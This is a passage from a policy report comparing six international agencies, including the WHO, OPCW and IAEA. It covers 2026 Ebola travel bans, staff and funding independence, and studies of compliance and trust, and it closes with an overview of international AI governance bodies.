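The bans had effects well beyond the countries that imposed them. KLM cancelled its flights to Uganda in May because other countries' rules would have applied to its crews, according to Reuters. In July the United States barred its own citizens in the DRC from flying home until they had spent 21 days in a third country.

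Uganda reported its cases openly and contained the outbreak at 20 cases and two deaths, which is roughly what the WHO hopes an affected government will do. In June Tedros visited an isolation centre in Kampala and said the restrictions were hurting Uganda's economy but doing little against the disease, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). The WHO recognised the end of the country's outbreak on 27 August, but on 2 December Kuwait imposed an entry ban that included Uganda (Al Amir, *Kuwait bans travellers from three Ebola-affected countries*, 2026).

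In the DRC the epidemic kept growing. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths there by 2 December. Health workers were following up about four in five contacts of patients each week, below the 95% target, in provinces where armed groups are fighting. The WHO also had a much smaller staff after recent funding cuts. In August the Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) warned that this could become the deadliest Ebola outbreak in history and called for more money and better coordination.

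### Distrust or politics at home?

Distrust of the WHO does not fully explain the bans. It is a natural explanation in the United States, which left the organisation in January 2026 and complained of political influence on it, but many governments with no such quarrel also impose bans. Canada suspended visas for people from the worst-affected countries in 2014 and did much the same in 2026. In early 2020, Italy, Singapore and Russia restricted travel from China within days of the WHO's declaration, as the United States did.

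Uganda is the best evidence against the distrust explanation. It called other countries' restrictions unfair, according to AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions*. Yet AJMC's *Uganda Closes Its High Traffic Border* (2026) reported that in May it had closed its own border with the DRC, against the WHO's advice. In October it also barred travellers who had been in the DRC from passing through the country, after two of them tested positive on reaching Kenya and Nigeria, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). Uganda's government had worked closely with the WHO and knew from experience the harm such measures do. It also bordered the country where the epidemic was, so it had better grounds for caution than Canada did.

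A rough calculation suggests that a distant country gains little from a travel ban. Between late August and early December 2026, the DRC confirmed about 70 cases a day. If people carry the virus for about ten days before falling ill, about 700 of the DRC's roughly 110 million people were incubating it at any time, or one in 157,000. A country that admits 1,000 Congolese travellers a month, drawn at random from the population, could expect one infected arrival every 13 years. The true risk is higher, particularly for neighbours with busy trade routes, because real travellers aren't a random sample and many cases go unrecorded. But even a risk ten times as high would mean one case every 16 months, and a prepared hospital system could isolate that patient.

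Health ministers face different incentives. Voters will ask why the border was open if an infected traveller arrives, whereas a ban mostly burdens foreigners and nobody can prove that it was unnecessary. Canada explicitly linked its 2026 ban to the football World Cup, which it was co-hosting. In a 2020 article on COVID-19, *Pandemic Response as Border Politics*, the political scientists Michael Kenwick and Beth Simmons found that public opinion and earlier investment in border controls both influenced governments' use of border restrictions. Worsnop's study of H1N1 also traces the barriers to domestic politics.

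The WHO sometimes made its advice sound stronger than it was. A team led by the physicist Matteo Chinazzi estimated in *Science* in 2020 that China's ban on travel out of Wuhan cut the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. They also found that even a 90% cut in travel to and from China would only modestly affect the epidemic unless governments also reduced transmission at home. New Zealand closed its border and imposed a strict lockdown, and had recorded only about 50 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. Governments had reason to doubt a blanket rule against travel restrictions when people could pass on the virus before they had symptoms. The rule is much easier to defend for Ebola, because patients aren't infectious until they fall ill.

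Some governments do follow the advice. In June 2026 the United States urged European countries to copy its Ebola ban during the World Cup, and the European Commission replied that there was no evidence that more border measures were needed. The EU's own committee of health officials had reached the same view in May. This position was easier to hold because Europe had few cases. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, EU governments had closed their external borders to most foreigners.

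Pakistan followed much more burdensome advice. In May 2014 the WHO declared an emergency over polio and recommended that Pakistan vaccinate everyone travelling abroad. Pakistan began doing so within weeks, although vaccinating travellers in airports and clinics was expensive and the recommendation was no more binding than the advice on Ebola. India already required proof of polio vaccination from Pakistani visitors, so a traveller without a certificate risked being turned back.

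## How far do staff and money make an agency independent?

When the United States left the WHO in January 2026, one of its complaints was that the organisation gave in to political pressure from its members. Governments can put pressure on an agency through its staff and its funding. The UN Charter forbids UN officials to take instructions from any government and bars governments from trying to influence them, and the IAEA's statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention contain similar rules. But even officials who follow these rules may be influenced by where they expect their next job to come from.

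### Career officials, borrowed experts and volunteers

The ITU, ICAO and the WHO rely heavily on career officials, who can in principle stay until they retire. Long service matters in work such as checking satellite filings, where staff need to know decades of rules and precedents. It also gives officials less reason to please a ministry at home. Nationality still affects hiring, because agencies spread posts among countries and governments lobby for their own citizens. A permanent staff is slow to take on new skills.

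Governments can lend an agency people who already have those skills, but those governments still control their pay and promotion. Borrowed experts made UNSCOM effective in Iraq, but they also let American intelligence agencies infiltrate it. The IAEA employs its inspectors itself, though it accepts some "cost-free experts" whose governments pay for them. Staff on loan also leave when their government withdraws from the agency. According to HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the United States recalled its personnel and contractors from the WHO's headquarters and offices around the world. Americans whom the WHO employed directly did not have to leave.

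The OPCW hires its own professional staff but normally lets them stay for only seven years. Under a 2003 decision, it replaces about a seventh of them each year. The limit brings in people with recent experience, lets people from more countries serve, and stops a permanent bureaucracy from forming. But if arrivals are evenly spread, the average staff member has served only three and a half years. An inspector who joined in 2013, when Syria declared its weapons, would normally have left by 2020, about five years before the OPCW could search Syria freely. Inspectors nearing the end of their term also need another job, often with a government laboratory or ministry at home.

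OPCW member states have gradually loosened the limit on staff service. In November 2023 they acknowledged that it might hamper the secretariat's work, and let the director-general keep up to ten people for up to three extra years (OPCW (2023)). In March 2025, the month inspectors returned to Syria, the Executive Council agreed that the agency could rehire up to 20 former staff, usually after a break of at least three years (OPCW (2025)). The council will review that decision in 2027. The head of the International Renewable Energy Agency warned in its *Staff Tenure Policy* that limits on service left the agency very vulnerable to losing knowledge and competent people.

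The IPCC's authors are volunteers whose universities and research institutes still pay them, so the panel gets specialists it could not afford to hire. Since no author has a career at the IPCC, governments have little to threaten them with. Their main loyalty is probably to their own field. Critics suspect that people who make their living studying climate change will exaggerate it, which is one reason the panel needs outside reviewers and a conflict-of-interest policy. Volunteers also need an employer that can spare them, which favours scientists from rich countries.

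### Choosing the person at the top

Governments influence the choice of senior staff more openly, because they make the appointments. Lall (2023) argues in *Making International Institutions Work* that formal rules offer limited protection against interference, particularly by powerful states.

The OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, won a second term without opposition in 2000. Two years later the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and called for his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was considering a war. In April 2002 members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year, after a successor had taken over, a tribunal of the International Labour Organization,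 which hears staff disputes for many agencies, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation.

The same month, the IPCC's members replaced their chair, Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who had spoken forcefully about human influence on the climate. A lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil had sent the White House a memo in 2001 asking whether Watson could be replaced. The United States backed Rajendra Pachauri, who won by 76 votes to 49. Even so, the IPCC's next report stated the case for human influence more firmly than the last. A chair can do little to change chapters that hundreds of outside scientists write.

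In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei as head of the IAEA, two years after he had contradicted it over Iraq. It found no rival with enough support, so he stayed, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. His successor, Yukiya Amano, told American diplomats before taking office that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on the main strategic questions, according to a cable that WikiLeaks published. Despite his sympathies, under Amano the agency kept reporting that Iran was within the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal after the United States abandoned it in 2018.

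An agency head's independence can also be compromised by wanting another job. Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, while he was running the IAEA. To be appointed, he would need the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, which had bombed Iran's nuclear sites five months earlier. Nobody has shown that his candidacy altered an IAEA report, but it makes Iran's suspicions harder to dispel.

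The OPCW chose its current head more quietly. Its Executive Council recommended Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss ambassador, by consensus as the only candidate, according to China Daily. Consensus avoids a divisive contest, but it also lets any influential government block a candidate it finds too independent.

### Who pays

An agency can spend its members' fees on any programme they have jointly approved, but donors earmark most voluntary contributions for a particular disease, country or project. The OPCW bases its fees on the UN's scale, which depends mainly on national income, and adjusts them for differences in membership (OPCW (2025)). The UN's scale caps each country's share at 22%.

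The WHO's figures in the table come from Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*, and the OPCW's come from the budget its members approved in November 2025 (OPCW 2025). The other figures are rounded annual amounts from recent budgets.

| Agency | Money | Share from governments' membership fees | Other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | About CHF 165 million a year | About two thirds | Companies' membership fees, satellite filing charges, sales of publications |
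| ICAO | About C$120 million a year, regular budget | About nine tenths | Mainly sales and services; donors fund extra projects |
| WHO | $3.1 billion in 2025 | 13% | 83% voluntary, most of it earmarked |
| IPCC | Less than CHF 10 million in a typical year | None | Voluntary payments, mostly from governments |
| OPCW | €82.9 million in 2026 | 96% | Mostly money left from earlier years; separate voluntary funds |
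| IAEA | Just over €400 million a year, regular budget | Nearly all | Separate voluntary funds for technical cooperation and other projects |

Each government chooses how many units to contribute to the ITU, from one sixteenth of a unit, an option for the poorest countries, to 40 or more. A unit has cost CHF 318,000 a year since 2006, so the smallest contribution is just under CHF 20,000. The United States has long paid for 30 units, about CHF 9.5 million, which is less than a tenth of the ITU's income from governments. This system makes the ITU less dependent on any one government than agencies that follow the UN scale. But a government can also choose to pay for few units and still get the full protection of the frequency register.

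The ITU also charges for processing satellite filings, typically tens of thousands of francs for a geostationary network, though each government gets one free filing a year. The ITU can cancel the filing if the operator doesn't pay, and few other agencies can withhold anything their debtors value as much.

### How earmarking steers the WHO

The WHO once depended mainly on its members' fees. Tedros told the World Health Assembly in May 2026 that voluntary contributions were 20% of the budget in 1950 and 80% by 2017, according to the People's Health Movement (2026), a network of health activists. In 2022 members agreed to raise their fees in stages to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. Fees had covered 16% of the approved budget in 2020–21 (WHO, 2025). Members agreed a 20% increase for 2024–25 and, in May 2025, another for the following two years.

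The news site Health Policy Watch reported that fees would make up 40% of the $4.2 billion core budget for 2026–27. The WHO's own figures imply a much smaller share. It expected $887 million in fees for 2024–25, excluding the United States. A 20% rise would bring that to about $1,064 million, or a quarter of the budget. The increase is consistent with the extra $90 million a year reported in eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. The same fees would have covered only a fifth of the $5.3 billion budget originally planned. Two more rises of 20% would bring the share to about 36% in 2030–31 if the budget stayed at $4.2 billion.

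The WHO has limited control over what it works on. In March 2025 its core programmes for 2024–25 appeared to have 96% of the money they needed, counting expected donations, yet the WHO was $317 million short for salaries. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) explains that the secretariat can't move earmarked money to areas that lack it. Programmes for universal health coverage, which include most work on particular diseases, had 108% of their budget, while emergency preparedness and response had 62%. Polio eradication, which is budgeted separately, had 175%. The ten largest contributors supplied 60% of the money for the core programmes.

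Only 8% of the $2.5 billion in donations that supported the WHO's programmes in 2025 was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme, according to Think Global Health. Donors chronically underfund some areas, including work on long-term conditions such as heart disease and diabetes. The WHO's secretariat uses its flexible money to fill these gaps, but in 2024–25 it expected only 42% of core funding to be flexible, including 19% from membership fees.

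Members vote to approve the whole programme, so a donor that pays for only part of it partly overrides their decision. Donors do have a reasonable case for earmarking. Parliaments want to know what their money achieved, and some programmes, such as polio eradication, would be far smaller without it. The secretariat would prefer the same money without conditions, but it might not get it.

### Does earmarking make the work worse?

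The best evidence comes from development lending. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) examines 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. It compares projects that had some earmarked money to projects that ran on core funds alone, allowing for differences between countries, sectors and years. It measures performance by how well the organisation did its own job, as rated by the organisation's evaluators on a six-point scale.

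Earmarked World Bank projects scored only 0.06 points lower on average, as if six projects in every hundred had dropped by one point. The effect on cost was much larger. Among some 3,000 projects with cost data, earmarked ones cost about one and a half times as much to supervise. Heinzel and colleagues attribute this to the time staff spend raising the money, dealing with donors and writing extra reports.

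Earmarking still went with lower ratings and higher costs when the researchers allowed for the possibility that donors earmark money for pet projects that were weak from the start. Donors favour some types of World Bank loan over others, whatever the merits of a particular project. The researchers therefore compared projects by how common earmarking was in their loan type that year, while controlling for how well other projects of that type performed.

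Performance was lower with earmarking at four of the five organisations, but the difference was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The difference also disappeared when the researchers looked at whether projects achieved their aims instead of how well the organisation had performed. Earmarking therefore seems more likely to take up staff time than to cause projects to fail. The study is only a rough guide to the six agencies in this report because none of the five organisations inspects weapons or sets safety standards, although staff at the six agencies also write reports for donors.

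### When the largest payer leaves

The United States had been paying the WHO about $111 million a year in fees and $570 million in voluntary contributions. Besides political influence, HHS complained of the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its refusal to reform, and its lack of accountability and transparency. HHS also said Americans had paid a disproportionate share of the cost.

Nobody replaced the money the United States used to pay. The 2025 fee increase brings in about $90 million a year, 13% of that amount. China promised $500 million over five years, which would add another $100 million a year if all of it were new. Germany, another large donor, halved its contribution.

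The WHO therefore lost more than a fifth of its staff and cut its planned core budget by 21%. It reduced its headquarters from 67 departments to 36, moved some disease surveillance work to Germany, and stopped leading some clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborns. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the fund that pays for the first days of an emergency held less than $20 million of its $100 million target as the Ebola epidemic took hold in the DRC.

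Washington also left without paying what it owed. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country had paid its debts. Tedros said in April 2026 that the money had still not arrived, according to Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief* (2026). In May the other members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid, as Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reported. That threat has no force against a government that considers itself no longer a member and that stayed away from the assembly for the first time, as EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* notes.

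The WHO's loss of American support was the largest, but other bodies lost it too. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the UN's climate convention. The State Department called them wasteful, ineffective or harmful. The United States had usually been one of the IPCC's main funders, giving around $2 million a year. It had already kept its officials away from an IPCC meeting in February 2025 and ended the contract for staff who supported the working group on limiting climate change.

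Lost funding has been easier to replace at the IPCC than at the WHO because the sums are so small. When the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, several European governments made up most of the difference. American scientists have also continued to contribute to the reports. When the government would not nominate researchers in 2025, a group of universities did so through the American Geophysical Union. Washington's refusal kept federal scientists out, but volunteers with university salaries could still take part.

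The United States did not leave the ITU, ICAO, the IAEA or the OPCW. All four give it something it would struggle to get alone, such as protected satellite frequencies, access for its airlines or inspectors in countries it distrusts. The WHO also offers things the United States needs, above all early news of outbreaks, but Washington believes it can get these through direct agreements with other governments.

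### Secure money and trust

Governments do not always trust agencies with secure funding more than those that rely on donations. Compulsory fees provide almost all of the OPCW's budget, but Russia rejects its findings on Syria. The US government dismissed the IAEA's findings on Iraq in 2003, although Iraqi oil revenue, not donations, paid for the inspections there. The IPCC relies on donations, and its account of climate science is the one governments use in negotiations.

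A small survey points the same way. Henderson (2026), in *International Organisations and Public Trust in a Multiplex World*, asked 188 Australians about the WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, which depends entirely on voluntary donations. Of these, 86% trusted UNICEF's health information and 82% trusted the WHO's. The sample is too small for the difference to mean much, and the WHO also gets most of its money from donors, but the survey gives no sign that relying on donors reduces public trust.

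Compulsory fees can also go unpaid or arrive late. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine as a member. American law forbids funding UN bodies that do so, so the United States stopped paying, and UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its fees. At the OPCW, 32 governments were behind with their payments in November 2025. Late payments that year forced it to take €3.0 million from its reserves, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

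Governments that pay in full can still limit an agency's work by freezing its budget. Members kept the OPCW's 2026 budget close to its previous level in cash terms, although travel and other costs were rising, and cut the planned number of industry inspections from 241 to 210. In its statement *Administrative and Financial Matters*, India's delegation to the OPCW objected that the budget could have covered all 241. In the earlier example of five violators among 5,000 plants, the cut would lower the chance of finding at least one in a year from about 22% to 19%.

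The OPCW still depends on donors for its most contentious work. Members decided that its mission in Syria should run mainly on voluntary contributions, and set aside only €438,498 for it from the previous years' surplus. The governments most willing to pay for the inspectors' travel, security and laboratory work there are likely to be those that already wanted Assad's weapons found.

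## Which features matter most when many organisations are compared?

The OPCW gets almost all its budget from compulsory fees and can inspect its members' chemical plants, while the WHO depends on donors and can't enter a country uninvited. If governments accept one agency's findings more readily than the other's, comparing only these two can't show whether funding or inspections made the difference. To separate the effects of such features, some researchers invent an organisation, vary its features at random and ask people to judge it. This isolates the effect of each feature but measures only opinions about an imaginary body. Others compare many real organisations, but something they didn't measure may explain the differences.

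### Penalties, inspections and a say in decisions

In *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) asked officials at real international organisations how far the members of an invented one would follow its rules. They invited about 12,000 permanent officials at 35 organisations in 2021, and 978 answered. The description of the invented organisation always included a secretariat with enough staff and money. Four other features had two versions each, and every official saw one of the 16 combinations, chosen at random.

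| Feature | Weaker version | Stronger version | Effect of the stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | The organisation publicly criticises rule-breakers | It can impose economic sanctions | +0.17 |
| Decisions | A few powerful members dominate | All members can take part | +0.15 |
| Checking | It relies on governments' own reports | It also uses other sources, including its own inspections | +0.08, not significant |
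| Expertise | In-house staff produce its knowledge | Staff work with outside experts | +0.06, not significant |

The scale ran from −2 ("not comply") to 2 ("fully comply"), with "don't know" at zero. "Barely comply" and "comply" are two points apart, so an effect of 0.17 is modest, equivalent to eight or nine officials in every hundred moving from the first answer to the second. The four features together explained less than 1% of the variation in the answers. The officials' own experience may explain more. Almost 80% of those at financial organisations expected members to comply, but 45% of those at security organisations expected little or no compliance. The result for decision-making is less firm than the result for sanctions, because it fell just short of statistical significance in the simplest analysis when Tokhi and colleagues left out the "don't know" answers.

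The two null results don't rule out that expertise and inspections matter. Both versions of the expertise feature gave the organisation experts, so the experiment tested only whether outsiders add anything to in-house staff. The estimate for inspections has a margin of error running from about −0.04 to 0.19, so inspections could help as much as sanctions do. They might also work mainly in combination with a strong penalty, as ICAO's audits seem to, but the draft doesn't test such combinations.

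Sanctions did better than public criticism, but every version of the organisation had some penalty, so public criticism may still be better than no penalty. The bigger limitation is that the officials were predicting what governments would do. Only about one in twelve of those invited took part, and the survey covered only one of the six agencies compared here, the IAEA.

### Being seen to get results

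Expert authority, the willingness to take advice without re-checking it, is easier to study by asking those who receive the advice. For *The heart of bureaucratic power* (2021), Liese, Herold and colleagues surveyed the heads of policy units, mostly in government ministries, in 121 countries. They asked about nine international bodies that advise on finance or farming, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and received 362 questionnaires, a response rate of 38%. Officials rated on a seven-point scale how far their unit had considered a body's advice because they saw the body as an expert whose advice needed no further examination. They also rated its impact (how effectively it helps solve global problems), its objectivity (freedom from ideological bias) and its impartiality (not favouring some countries' interests).

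The researchers compared different officials' views of the same organisation on the same topic, so an organisation's size or general fame can't account for the results. The table gives the change in deference, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), associated with a rise of one standard deviation in each factor. The last column adjusts for pressure from others, the organisation's power to coerce, and how well the advice matched what the government already wanted.

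| What varied | Change in deference | After allowing for other motives |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived impact | +0.53 | +0.36 |
| Smaller economy, as a sign that the ministry has few experts of its own | +0.18 | +0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Perceived impartiality | −0.04, not significant | −0.05, not significant |

Advice that matched the government's wishes also got more deference (+0.21), the second strongest effect once the researchers included it in their analysis. Of the four factors, only perceived impact still mattered where officials thought an organisation could coerce their country or felt pressure from others to follow its advice.

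Each official rated both impact and deference, so someone who simply likes the IMF may have scored it high on both. Liese and colleagues tested for this problem and found no sign of it, but acknowledge that the test has limits. Deference could also raise the impact ratings, rather than the reverse, if officials who rely on a body's advice come to think well of its results.

The finding on impartiality is the most surprising, since Iran and Russia accuse inspectors of bias whenever an inspection goes against them. Liese and colleagues separately checked the cases where advice was unwelcome, which is when bias should matter most, and again found no effect. But they had only 94 such ratings, and the margin of error runs from about −0.3 to +0.2. The result also may not apply to inspections, because a unit weighing advice on tax policy has far less at stake than a government accused of using sarin.

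People can trust an organisation's information without thinking the organisation is effective. In Henderson's small Australian survey, most people trusted the WHO's health information, but only 36% rated the WHO effective, compared with about 55% for UNICEF. If ministries see the WHO the same way, doubts about its results may weaken it more than a lack of credibility does.

### Independence on paper and in practice

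Economists have long worried that officials beyond governments' control will expand their budgets and pursue their own goals. Lall argues in the 2017 article *Beyond Institutional Design* that governments are the greater danger. They create an organisation to serve a common purpose, but once it exists, each has reasons to use it for national ends. If so, organisations with more policy autonomy should perform better.

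Lall tested this on 53 organisations. Performance ratings came from reviews by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments, most of which covered results, cost-effectiveness and responsiveness to the people and groups concerned. An index of policy autonomy combined six items:

- Staff propose new policies.
- Staff draft the budget.
- Staff prepare the governing bodies' agendas.
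- Governing bodies decide by majority vote and not by unanimity.
- Part of the donations comes from outside governments.
- The organisation earns part of its own income.

Lall scored each organisation's autonomy twice, once from its formal rules and once from its accounts and a survey that all 53 answered. Autonomy in practice was associated with better performance, strongly in five of six analyses, while autonomy on paper had no significant link with performance in any of them. The two scores correlated at only 0.35, so formal rules accounted for about 12% of the variation in practice. Lall reports that this correlation isn't statistically significant, but a standard test on 53 cases would find that it is. Rules may therefore matter somewhat more than the article suggests, but they are still a poor guide to how much autonomy an organisation has in practice.

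Two UN food agencies in Rome, the FAO and the World Food Programme (WFP), illustrate the gap. Both have nearly universal membership, about 4,000 staff, and rules that give officials wide freedom. In practice, committees of government delegates draw up the FAO's main programmes, and its governing bodies decide almost everything by consensus, although its constitution provides for votes. At the WFP, officials write the plans, and the board often votes on sensitive matters. During the Cold War, the WFP ran projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite informal American opposition. It has spent about 7% of its budget on administration since its creation, while the FAO has spent around a fifth for most of its history.

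Lall attributes the WFP's freedom partly to its allies. About 1,250 non-governmental organisations help to deliver its food, and some lobby their own governments when those governments try to interfere. Emergency logistics is also too technical for most delegates to second-guess.

Success can also bring autonomy, because governments leave a competent organisation alone. Lall acknowledges this and found signs of it in both food agencies. A statistical check meant to isolate the effect of autonomy gave the same result, but it assumes that technical work improves performance only through autonomy, which nobody can verify. More than three quarters of the 53 organisations work on development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, so the findings apply better to aid bodies than to inspectorates.

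The index also gives organisations a higher score for independence if they get money from sources other than governments, which critics of the WHO call dependence. In 2009–11 the WHO was the only one of the 53 that got more than half its contributions from such sources. Lall defines autonomy as freedom from interference by states, and a government can't stop the WHO's work on polio by withholding its fees if other donors are paying. Henderson names the service organisation Rotary International and the Gates Foundation as the campaign's principal funders. But those donors have chosen polio, and the critics are asking whether the WHO can set its own priorities, whoever pays. Money without conditions from many sources would satisfy both Lall and the critics, but the WHO gets little of it.

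### What makes people believe an international body

Governments answer to voters, so advice can be easier for them to follow when the public believes it. In April 2022, Kim, Woo and Yang showed 2,865 American adults four statements correcting myths about COVID-19 (*Effect of international organizations' direct engagement with the public*, 2026). Some participants read that the statements came from "public health officials". Others read that they came from the WHO, which was described neutrally, with emphasis on its 8,000 experts, or with mention of concerns about its deference to China.

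Average trust in the statements was about the same in all four groups. Only people who identified with neither main party trusted the WHO's version more than the officials', especially after reading about its experts. Democrats and Republicans had mostly already made up their minds. Because the WHO was compared with another official source, the experiment shows only that it had little advantage over domestic officials, not that it lacks credibility.

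Kim and colleagues review earlier experiments showing that an endorsement can help. Americans were more willing to back a military intervention when the UN Security Council had approved it unanimously than when members had disagreed. People who learned that the WHO advised against closing borders supported closures less, so ministers who fear voters' anger may have more room to follow that advice than they think. But a WHO endorsement of a vaccine worked no better than one from other credible organisations, and conservatives thought a development plan less important once they knew it came from the UN.

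Procedure seems to matter more to people who deal with these bodies professionally. In 2024, Custer, Heinzel and colleagues asked about 2,000 officials, activists, business people and academics in 148 low- and middle-income countries and territories to rate invented aid organisations (*Good Governance and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*). Consulting local people or civil society raised confidence in an organisation's decision-making by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale, a duty to investigate complaints by 0.36, and publishing project information by 0.34. A seat on the governing body for the respondent's country added 0.13, or about twice that if it came with equal votes. Whether the organisation's head came from the respondent's country made no significant difference.

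The same people then rated real organisations. Across the 23 that Custer and colleagues could analyse, only the participation of outside groups was still associated with higher ratings. The other reforms may not raise ratings among people who have never heard of them. Organisations may also reform because they are unpopular, which would hide any benefit. Only about 4% of the people invited answered these questions, so the results may overrepresent those who care about how such bodies work.

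### The six agencies side by side

The table scores the six agencies on the explanations that these studies and the individual cases suggest. The scores are judgements and leave out many exceptions.

| Agency | Does following the rule pay? | Does it have its own information? | Does anyone impose a cost? | Are staff and money secure? | Do members have a fair say? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
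| ITU | Usually | Little | Sometimes; it cancels unused entries | Mostly | Mostly | Governments follow the frequency rules; jammers ignore them |
| ICAO | Partly | Yes, from audits | Often; foreign regulators restrict airlines | Mostly | Mostly | Many governments fix faults, slowly; armies ignore it |
| WHO | Often not | Partly, from news and informal reports | Rarely | No | Yes | Governments believe its outbreak reports but close borders |
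| IPCC | It sets no rule, and cutting emissions mostly benefits others | Yes, from published research | No | Partly | Yes, and any member can block a decision | Governments accept its findings; global emissions have grown |
| OPCW | For most members | Yes, from inspections and laboratories | Rarely | Money mostly, staff less so | Yes | Members destroyed their declared stocks; Russia rejects its findings of blame |
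| IAEA | For most members | Yes, at declared sites | Sometimes; UN sanctions or military attack | Mostly | Partly; some can't sit on its Board | Most governments accept inspections; the United States overruled it on Iraq, and Iran shut it out of bombed sites |

Six cases are too few to establish what each feature causes. Five features that an agency either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways, and six agencies cover at most six of them. All six recruit real experts, so comparing them can't show what expertise contributes. They are also well-known survivors, and the table omits bodies that governments closed or never noticed. Knowing the outcome also affects the scoring, especially in the first column, because a scorer who knows that governments followed a rule may assume that it benefited them.

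The most serious difficulty is that governments design agencies to suit the problem. They give an agency inspectors where they expect cheating, and the ITU needs few because interference is easy to notice. Suppose there are 200 agreements, half on easy problems and half on hard ones, and that inspectors make no difference to the easy agreements but raise the share of hard ones that governments keep from 30% to 50%.

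| | Agreements kept, with inspectors | Agreements kept, without inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 9 of 10 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Hard problems | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 49 of 90 (54%) | 87 of 110 (79%) |

Inspectors help in this example, yet agreements with them look 25 points worse overall. For the same reason, the open defiance that the OPCW and the IAEA have faced is not evidence that inspections or compulsory fees are useless.

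### Which explanations survive

Comparing one agency's successes with its own failures is fairer, because its staff, funding and voting rules are roughly the same in both.

| Agency | What a government did | What a government refused to do | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Keep to agreed frequencies | Stop deliberate jamming | A jammer wants the interference |
| ICAO | Thailand repaired its regulator | Russia won't accept responsibility for flight MH17 | Foreign regulators could restrict Thai airlines but had little left to threaten Russia with |
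| WHO | Pakistan vaccinated travellers against polio | Many governments won't keep borders open during Ebola outbreaks | India could turn unvaccinated travellers back; nobody penalises a travel ban |
| OPCW | Syria's new government opened undeclared sites | Assad's government kept them hidden | The new government gains from exposing the old one |
| IAEA | Iran kept to the 2015 limits on enrichment for several years | Iran won't open its bombed sites | The 2015 deal lifted UN sanctions; Iran now fears that inspections will help an attacker |

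In every row, the government's own stake changed while the agency stayed much the same. This supports self-interest and outside penalties as explanations more than any others. The officials in the experiment by Tokhi and colleagues also expected sanctions to work best. Some cases don't fit. Canada barred travellers from the Ebola countries in 2026 and the European Union did not, although neither faced a penalty for a ban. The EU's own health officials had agreed with the WHO, so governments may follow international advice more readily when their own experts confirm it.

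An agency's own information has a narrower role, and it helps most when someone outside the agency is ready to use it. The IAEA was right about Iraq in 2003 and the United States invaded anyway, so good evidence doesn't restrain a determined government. But foreign regulators relied on ICAO's audit to act on Thailand's failings. When the WHO published suspected Marburg cases in Tanzania in 2025, that alone made the government's denial hard to sustain.

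There is better evidence that secure staffing and funding help an agency do good work than that they make it more likely to be obeyed. Lall's results link freedom from interference to better performance, and Liese and colleagues' work suggests that a reputation for results earns deference. Together, these findings imply that independence could raise trust over time, but neither study followed organisations from independence through better performance to greater trust.

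Both experiments on invented organisations support giving members a fair say, though they measured only opinion. Among the six, the best evidence is the IPCC, whose findings even oil exporters approve. Members can have a say without having a veto, but the IPCC gives them both, which is how its timetable came to stall. The OPCW's members can outvote an objector, as they did with Russia over Syria, but Russia still didn't accept the results.

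## What international AI bodies exist or have been proposed?

No international body for AI can inspect a laboratory or make a binding rule. Governments have so far set up arrangements only for study, advice and discussion. The table lists the main ones as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who set it up | What it produces | Can it make binding rules? | Can it inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | A yearly report and shorter briefs | No | No |
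| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly, 2025 | A yearly meeting and a summary | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England | An assessment of general-purpose AI | No | No |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members, 2024 | Joint tests and testing methods | No | No, though its members test models at home |
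| US–China AI dialogue | The two governments, 2026 | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | No | No |

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must write one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may add briefs on particular subjects. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like the IPCC's. Military AI is outside the Panel's remit.

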